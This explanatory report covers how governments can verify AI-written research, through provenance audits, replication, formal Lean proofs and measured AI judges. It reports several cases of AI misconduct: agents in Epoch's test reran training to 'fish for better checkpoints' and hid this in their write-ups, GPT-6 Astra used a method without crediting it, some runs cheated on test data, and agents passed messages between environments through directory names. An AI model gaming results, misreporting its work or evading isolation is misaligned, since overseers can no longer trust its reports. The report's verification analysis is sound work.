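| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source really supports the claim, divided by all citations | 35 of 50, or 70% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions, divided by all such conflicts | 1 of 4, or 25% |
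| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 15 minutes |

The invented report looks well documented by the first measure alone, but the second shows that three in ten of its citations don't support their claims, and the third shows that the agent left out most of the disagreement in the literature. Governments should care most about audit effort, because it determines how many claims an expert can check in a day. Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if checking its work takes far less effort than producing it.

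They did not test this proposal on a working system. Contradiction transparency will be hard to measure, because someone must first find every conflict the agent could have reported. The recorded reasoning steps would also be the model's own account of how it reached its conclusion, and such accounts are often unfaithful. An agent might also learn to score well without improving its work. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which measures breaks in the reasoning of AI-written papers, found that a model told to avoid these patterns improved its scores without repairing the reasoning.

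*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a similar working system built by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. XCIENTIST starts from an evidence graph made from about 50,000 computer science papers. The graph stores each paper's methods, limitations, comparison methods and test conditions, along with quotations from the text. XCIENTIST consults the graph when it proposes an idea and again when it plans the experiment. Before each stage, it lists the comparison and files the stage must produce, and a separate checking agent inspects them before work continues.

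Wang and colleagues use the term claim drift for an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the system presents as supported and the evidence for it. Drift can occur between a source and the idea based on it, between the idea and the code, or between the experiment and the conclusion. In one project, XCIENTIST was supposed to add corrections to an existing traffic forecasting model, but the first version it built replaced the model. If it had reported that version's score as a test of the corrections, that would have been claim drift. The system can change its plan as long as the report reflects the change.

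The audit claim drift rate is the share of examined claims that are either confirmed mismatches or unverifiable because the records are too thin. Across three research tasks and the three kinds of link, the rate was 3.6 to 16.7% for XCIENTIST and 10 to 100% for three other systems. The separate counts of mismatches and unverifiable claims are more informative. The last column gives the further mismatches that an AI reviewer found when it searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims.

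| System | Links examined | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Further mismatches on second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

XCIENTIST's advantage in the first review came almost entirely from better records. The second review found support for 135 of the 198 links that could not be verified at first, so here too most of them were sound. It also brought confirmed mismatches to about 1% of links for XCIENTIST and 14% for the other three systems combined, so a good deal of drift can apparently go undetected when a system's records are thin.

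XCIENTIST's developers ran this audit and designed both the records and the questions. The questions for each system were also about that system's own claims, and XCIENTIST had about three times as many questions as any other system. If many of them concerned claims that were easy to verify, they would have lowered its rate. When people reviewed 20 of the automatic verdicts, they kept 14 and changed the other six to "supported", five of them after finding records that the automatic audit hadn't used. An outside team could measure the advantage by drawing up the list of claims for every system and giving each audit the same access to the records.

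## Re-running and replicating the research

Even if a number can be traced to the run that produced it, the experiment may have been bad. To check whether it was sound, somebody has to repeat at least part of it. The ministry could repeat its flood study in five ways, each of which takes more work than the last and can expose errors that the earlier ones miss.

| What the ministry repeats | Errors it can expose | Errors that can survive |
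|---|---|---|
| The same code on the same data with the same seeds | A 12% that no run produced, or that another run produced | Faulty code, a lucky seed, a bad comparison |
| The same code and data with new seeds | A 12% that depended on one lucky seed | Faulty code, a method that happens to suit these floods |
| The method, in a new program written from its description | Coding slips, and steps the report left out | Flaws in the data or in the design of the study |
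| The study, on new floods | A method that works only on the old floods | Flaws that the old and new data share |
| The physical measurements, in a laboratory or on a river | Faulty instruments, wrong assumptions about the physical world | Mistakes that the second team makes too |

The ministry could also repeat the whole research process by giving the same agent the same question fifty times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) did this with a small problem. The agents tried to improve a working program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score, measured on one million flights that no agent saw, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

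When the researchers re-ran an agent's finished program from scratch, the score changed by only about 0.0002. When they had the same agent repeat the task, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, about fifty times as large as that change. When they tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained. A verifier who only re-ran the finished program would have reproduced its score almost exactly but learned very little about whether the improvement would last.

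All three checks missed one flaw. The task description called one column the scheduled departure time, but it held the time the plane actually left, which nobody knows before departure. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka disclose this, and it doesn't affect their comparisons between runs. But the data for later flights has the same flaw, so even testing on new data could not reveal it. The rainfall error in the flood study could go undetected in the same way if the ministry prepared next winter's data with the old program.

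The cost of these checks varies widely. Each training run in the flight study was limited to two minutes, so an exact rerun cost almost nothing. A new attempt by an agent cost between $0.08 and $1.86 at list prices, depending on the software around the model. Each new seed requires another full run, which is cheap here but not for a study that needs thousands of hours on AI chips. New data were easy to get because records of later flights already existed, whereas the ministry has to wait for new floods.

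A few new seeds may not be enough either. In the flight study, comparisons based on three runs of each agent put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and the researchers estimate they would have needed 39 to 113 runs of each to tell the agents apart reliably. Comparing two methods takes fewer runs if both can use the same seeds, because some of the luck then cancels out. Prime Intellect, a company that ran about 100 attempts by AI agents to speed up the training of a language model, reports that several models rebuilt their testing around such comparisons. In 42 of the attempts, the agents found that repeating a recipe with the same seed still gives slightly different results, but these differences are much smaller than those between seeds.

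### How luck survives an exact rerun

Suppose a new forecasting method has no effect at all, and its measured improvement varies around zero from run to run. The agent tries it 20 times and reports the best result. If the runs are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that all *n* of them fall below a value *x* is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single run does. The average value of the best run is therefore

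∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve itself and the answer is in standard deviations above the true average.

| Runs tried | Average value of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the improvement in the flood study varies by six percentage points from run to run, the best of 20 runs of a useless method would show an improvement of about 11% on average, and the best of 40 about 13%. The reported 12% could therefore be luck alone, even though the log records that the agent obtained this result and the same code with the same seed will give 12% every time.

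Re-running the experiment with new seeds will expose this if the luck came from the seed. If the agent instead tried forty different methods and kept the one that happened to suit the past five years' floods, new seeds will still give roughly 12%. Only testing the method on new floods can show that it has no general advantage.

Making many attempts is not wrong in itself, but luck can inflate the final score when researchers use the same result to choose the best attempt and to report how well it did. The flight study avoided this by choosing the best of three rule-abiding attempts on one set of flights and measuring it on another. Keeping the best of three raised the typical score by 0.0081.

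Whoever picks the best run should also read its code. Ten of the 312 runs in the main part of the flight study broke the rules about data, for instance by training on the labelled file meant for testing. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a buyer who chose by score alone would have picked a run that cheated. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

### The agents that fished for better results

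Epoch AI caught two agents reporting lucky runs in its InnovationEval test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither agent had seen, and the agents had no internet access.

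Neither agent came close. Both then repeated almost identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look better. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out.

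On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Its method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from out-of-scope tricks, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both write-ups explained their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so checking individual sentences against the log would not have been enough.

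The test covered only one problem and two models, so it can't establish how often agents fish for results. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, since SDPO is a human idea that worked and nobody counted the human ideas that failed. Neither reservation matters much for a verifier, because the agents fished for results without being told to deceive, and Epoch found out from the transcripts.

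### Registered plans, full lists of runs and unseen data

A ministry can use three remedies against lucky results, all of which medicine and psychology tried before AI agents existed.

Before the runs start, the agent's operator deposits a **registered plan** that fixes the main measure, the comparison method, the floods to include, the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them. A timestamped hash is enough to prove later that nobody changed the plan. The plan need not cover everything, because an agent needs freedom to explore. The agent can explore without restriction, then freeze one method and register a single final test.

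There is good evidence that registration changes what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Registration became standard around 2000. Of the trials published before then, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Other things also changed in those years, such as the quality of ordinary treatment, but the drop is very large.

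**Disclosure of every run.** If the ministry knows that the agent made 20 attempts, it can raise the threshold that the best result must meet. A single run of a useless method has a 5% chance of scoring more than 1.64 standard deviations above the average. The best of 20 such runs has the same 5% chance of scoring more than 2.80 standard deviations above it. The ministry can't make this correction without the true number of attempts, so a full list of runs is more useful to it than a polished account of the best one.

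**Data the agent never saw.** The ministry could hold back data on last winter's floods and test the finished program on it once, after delivery. If the operator could submit twenty programs and see each score, they could again pick the best of twenty. River levels are often public, so the agent may already have seen last winter's data, and only floods that happen after delivery are certain to be new.

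I would put the money into unseen data if only one of the three were affordable.

 It is the only remedy that works even if the operator lies about the plan and the number of runs.

### Agents that rebuild published studies

Much of this re-running is dull work, and agents might do it for the ministry. CORE-Bench, which Princeton researchers published in 2024, tests the easier half of the job. An agent receives the code and data from a published paper and has to get the code running and report particular results. At first, the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, or 95% after the researchers corrected grading errors, and they declared the benchmark solved. The same model had scored only 42% with different software around it.

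Rebuilding a method from its description is harder. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent satisfied 21% of the rubric items. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in the field reached 41% after 48 hours of work.

Agents have improved since, at least where the analysis is fairly standard. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents re-implement the analyses in social science papers. For the three best agents, the new result had the same direction as the published one over 85% of the time and fell within the published 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. The second measure is more demanding, because guessing would get the direction right about half the time. GPT-5.4 did best, mostly because its software let it use many more tokens, which also made the analysis slower and more expensive.

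Up to three in ten results therefore fell outside the published interval, and a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the agent or the paper was wrong. A ministry should treat a failed rebuild as a reason to investigate further. A successful rebuild is better evidence, provided the agent couldn't see the number it was trying to reproduce.

The newest models still struggle with frontier machine learning. Epoch also tried InnovationEval on models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and on Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text. None matched the original score. GPT-6 Astra came closest by building on a partial version of SDPO, which it never mentioned, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

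### When the original authors grade the agent

Another way to test an agent is to give it a question that people have already answered in unpublished work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

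The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as findings. One reviewer wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235, so they did not run out of money.

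Automated reviewers had warned the agents of many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. R&D World reports that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient automated reviewer and cited its verdict in their final reports.

Two failures are too few to establish a failure rate, since the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 66%. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. The two cases show in detail how competent engineering can end in poor research. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in much the same ways.

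*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) appears to show the opposite. On eight AI research problems, models designed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. But Sherburn set the problems and measured progress with a score, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluation had to decide what would count as an answer. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8. The flood study falls between the two, because forecast error is easy to score once someone has chosen the right comparison and floods.

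A ministry could run its own shadow evaluation on a question its forecasters have answered but not published.

### Work that needs a laboratory

Somebody has to repeat an experiment to confirm that a chemical reaction took place, because a rerun on a computer can't show it. This is by far the slowest and most expensive check. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, took eight years and about $2 million. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50, at roughly $40,000 each. None of the original papers gave enough detail for the team to design a repeat without further information. The effects the team found were typically 85% smaller than the published ones.

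Robots can speed up the experiments, but somebody still has to check what they measured. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose team reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether the lab had identified those compounds correctly from its measurements.

Credit for a discovery needs checking too. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

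The dispute involves two claims that need different evidence. Whether the enzymes work as described has to be tested in a laboratory, ideally one with no stake in who gets the credit. If the Copenhagen group had already found the same thing, that would make the biology more believable and Claude's contribution smaller. How much Claude contributed depends on what it had been told before it proposed the system. Dated records of the conversations and the group's own notebooks could settle much of this, but repeating the experiment would not. GPT-6 Astra's unacknowledged use of SDPO raises the same difficulty, and the evidence in that case was also in the transcript.

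### What governments fund and require

Governments have paid for replication on a large scale, though mostly of research done by people. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began SCORE, a programme to develop quick ways of predicting which findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up. To test the predictions, SCORE's researchers had to reproduce and replicate a large number of published studies.

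Researchers first tried to reproduce results from 600 papers, but the data were available for only about a quarter. Of the 143 papers they could test, about 54% gave precisely the same result and 74% gave at least roughly the same one. In a separate set of 164 papers, the findings of about half held up on new data, and the effects were typically less than half their original size.

Missing data stopped far more of these reproductions than wrong results did, and a more capable AI agent would not have helped. This strengthens the case for making data, code and seeds a condition of payment, since they are much easier to collect on delivery than five years later.

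In the United States, the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* of May 2025 directs federal agencies to rely on research that is reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and structured so that its hypotheses could be proved false, among other criteria. When research substantially affects important policies, agencies must, with some exceptions, publish the data and models behind it, including source code. An American agency that changed its flood warnings because of an AI-written study would probably have to publish the study's data and models.

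Few scientists object to those principles, but their enforcement is controversial. Each agency head picks a senior appointee to oversee complaints, which can lead to corrections of scientific information and discipline for staff. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that political appointees could use these powers to suppress findings they dislike. The worry is reasonable, since almost any study falls short of a perfect standard and an official can choose which studies to examine. A strict demand for reproducibility could also exclude good evidence that can't be repeated, such as measurements of a single disaster, or can't be published, such as patients' records.

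The order sets standards but does not set aside money for replications. An agency could reduce the risk that politics decides which studies are replicated by choosing them at random from those that matter most to its decisions, and by giving the work to a body whose staff the agency head cannot fire.

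## Mathematical results and machine-checked proofs

Mathematics avoids many of the difficulties of repeating an experiment. Checking a proof requires no laboratory or field data, and repeated attempts cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the author. This makes mathematics the easiest kind of AI research to verify, although people still have to check that the formal theorem matches the intended claim.

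Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check everything their work depends on. Lean's users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

### A small proof in Lean

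This complete example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) as even if it equals 2k for some natural number k. The statement after it is that if a and b are even, so is a + b. The last three lines prove this by taking a k with a = 2k and an m with b = 2m, then using k + m as the number whose double is a + b. A program called `omega`, which comes with Lean, does the remaining arithmetic.

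Lean turns those three lines into a much longer chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. The kernel would reject a bad step whether it came from a bug in `omega` or from a language model, so the verifier doesn't need to know how reliable the model is.

### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the paper. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. Formally, there is one point x where f is at least as large as everywhere else:

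∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Suppose the translator swaps the first two parts:

∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Now x may depend on y, so anyone can prove the statement in one line by choosing x = y. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid, even though the statement is not the intended one.

A faulty definition can cause the same problem. If the definition of `IsEven` had n = k instead of n = 2 * k, every number would be even, and Lean would still accept the proof above unchanged. In Mathlib's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a translator who picks the wrong kind of number may also change what a theorem means. The instructions for the translation system *AIProver* (2026) warn against this mistake.

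The verifier must also look for gaps. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will continue with only a warning. An author can also add the hardest step as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. When OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten research results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) took the absence of any `sorry` as a sign that every step was sound, but that check would miss an added axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and also reveals any `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics needs at most Lean's three standard axioms.

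The checker may also be faulty. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

### How often translations go wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted the translations that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, and those that AI judges then accepted as having the right meaning.

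| System | Compiled | Compiled and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but they also raised the number of translations that compiled with the wrong meaning from 9 to 76, according to the judges. A model that keeps editing a statement until it compiles may remove part of its meaning. Human reviewers examined all 67 rejected translations from the version with every tool and confirmed 54 as real errors, or 27% of the translations that compiled.

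The newer models probably do much better. AI reviewers found real errors in only four of these models' 54 rejected translations and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. But nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Research papers are also likely to be harder to translate, because they often use concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain.

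People make these mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a popular test of AI provers cannot be solved as written because of slips such as missing brackets.

An automatic translator may hide the error a verifier is looking for. *LeanSide* (2026) studied a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that the tool misrepresented 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the tool corrected it because Lean would not compile the step otherwise. A ministry that ran a flawed paper through such a tool could get a valid proof of a corrected version and not learn that the paper was wrong.

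### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, claims that a fluid's speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on it. This would settle the problem, because the official description allows such a force in two of its four versions. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

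Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean's acceptance is good evidence for the theorem, but mathematicians still have to check the paper's argument by hand.

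A valid proof also does not establish who deserves credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Settling the dispute would require records of data access and model training.

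### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

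The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it includes only problems noticed within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

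A complete Lean proof cannot depend on a sign error in one of its steps. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the statements and definitions in papers that have a Lean proof, and read line by line only the papers that don't. The reading is slow because many of the papers are badly written. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

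Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would show how often the model succeeds, which would help a reader decide how far to trust the proofs that nobody has formalised. The validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on these failures, whereas the findings of a flood study can depend on which runs were discarded.

### Who reviews the results

OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but the group did not endorse the manuscripts. On October 25 it advised companies not to choose who sees results first. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the group's reasons, including unequal access, biased selection and the risk that a company benefits from the reviewers' reputations. The group recommended that companies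 post results and Lean proofs in scientific repositories, explain how they selected the problems, and fund experts to analyse the work.

The next day, OpenAI announced three more results, two of which had selected reviewers. One was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Its reviewers included two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they worked without pay or a confidentiality agreement and stressed that taking part did not certify the result. The proof was already public, so anyone else could check it.

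The other concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists reviewed it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on November 10 the physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They published the code but not the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. The result covers only the first half of the Yang–Mills Millennium problem.

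The review of the Riemann Hypothesis proof later that month was much more open. The 1859 conjecture concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean that anyone could download. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it.

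Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers copied this statement into a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. The volunteers also exported the raw proof to a file that could not run any hidden program, and ran several independent checkers on it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes and another just over three.

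On November 22 the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

People could check the result so quickly because they had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof. A government that commissions a proof could likewise have its own experts write the statement first, then accept any proof of it that passes the checkers.

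### Proving a program correct

The same method works for software. The theorem then says that, for every permitted input, the program's output meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. The ministry could require that its flood program never use data from after the forecast time t. For any two data sets D and D′,

if D and D′ agree up to time t, then forecast(D, t) = forecast(D′, t).

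A proof of this covers every possible data set, whereas a test covers only the ones somebody tries. The proof would rule out a coding error that let the program use later rainfall, as long as the dates in the data are right. But a program that used the mislabelled departure times from the flight-delay study could meet the specification and still use information from the future.

Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, took about 20 person-years, and assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the project also had to revise its specification many times before it matched what the designers intended.

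AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications, mostly for small programs. The models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and for 27% of those in Lean. Models have become far better at mathematics since then. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work will be deciding what the program should do and stating it correctly.

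### Formal guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose similar guarantees for AI. Their approach combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification within that model, or at least give an upper limit on the probability that it fails. They argue that tests cannot cover every situation a powerful system might meet. A proof would also hold for a system that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

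Narrow guarantees for neural networks already exist. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of small networks for a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly which advice was acceptable for which inputs.

Nobody can write a comparable formula for "this model cannot help anyone design a pathogen". The formula would have to specify which of all possible conversations would help someone, and that depends on what the person already knows, what equipment they have, and how the pathogen behaves. The claim "this drug works" has the same problem. A proof could show that the drug works in a mathematical model of the body, but only trials on patients can show whether it works in people.

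*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs can't give strong guarantees against the dangers people fear most, because a proof applies to a model of the world, and nobody can model human biology accurately enough or measure its present state in enough detail. If OpenAI's proof is right, even the well-tested Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid to reach infinite speed, which no real fluid can do. Dalrymple and colleagues account for uncertainty in the model, but the guarantee is then only as good as the estimate of that uncertainty.

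Dickson's objection is convincing for broad claims about safety, but much less so for proofs about the ordinary software that surrounds a model, such as a proof that agents in separate test environments cannot exchange messages. The specification for such a proof still has to cover every route a message could take. A specification that covered only file contents would have missed the directory names that OpenAI's agents used to pass messages before the Hugging Face attack.

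## Measuring the errors of an AI verifier

Most research can't be turned into a formal statement for a proof checker, so somebody has to read it, and there are too few people to read it all. A ministry that receives hundreds of AI-written studies will probably have another AI system grade most of them. This verifier will make mistakes, but the ministry can measure how often and use the error rates to work out how far to trust its verdicts.

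### How an AI judge is set up

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to judge 135 AI-written papers. The model ran as an agent that could open each submission's code and logs as well as the paper. It answered each rubric question separately with a pass, a fail or "undetermined", and gave a written justification and pointers to the evidence, so a person who doubts a verdict can look up the file behind it.

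A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the judge graded every submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three runs passed it. If each run had a 10% chance of wrongly passing an item, independently of the others, this rule would cut the chance to about 0.4%. Repeated grading doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake on an item in every run.

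The researchers used a machine because there was so much to grade. The 135 submissions had 10,638 rubric questions in total, so four runs required more than 42,000 answers. Grading took 63 hours, while producing the papers took 1,943 hours. A person who spent five minutes on each question would need almost 900 hours to answer them all once.

Lee and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. When both models graded the same 52 submissions four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on individual questions, but its inconsistent answers were more often on questions that decided a paper's grade. The researchers chose GPT-6 Astra partly for its consistency, but noted that a consistent judge can still be wrong.

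### From a pass rate to the share of sound reports

To measure a judge's accuracy, the ministry has people label a sample of reports as sound or unsound without seeing the judge's verdicts. It then calculates the share of sound reports that the judge passes, *s*, and the share of unsound reports that it passes, *f*. If θ is the true share of sound reports in a new batch, the judge's overall pass rate will be

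*p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Suppose a judge passes 40% of the reports the ministry receives, and in the labelled sample it passes 90% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones. The true share of sound reports is then (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 29%. For 1,000 reports, the results would look like this:

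| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 257 | 29 | 286 |
| Unsound | 143 | 571 | 714 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Only 257 of the 400 passed reports, about 64%, are sound. The ministry can use the correction to estimate how many bad reports passed, but not to identify them.

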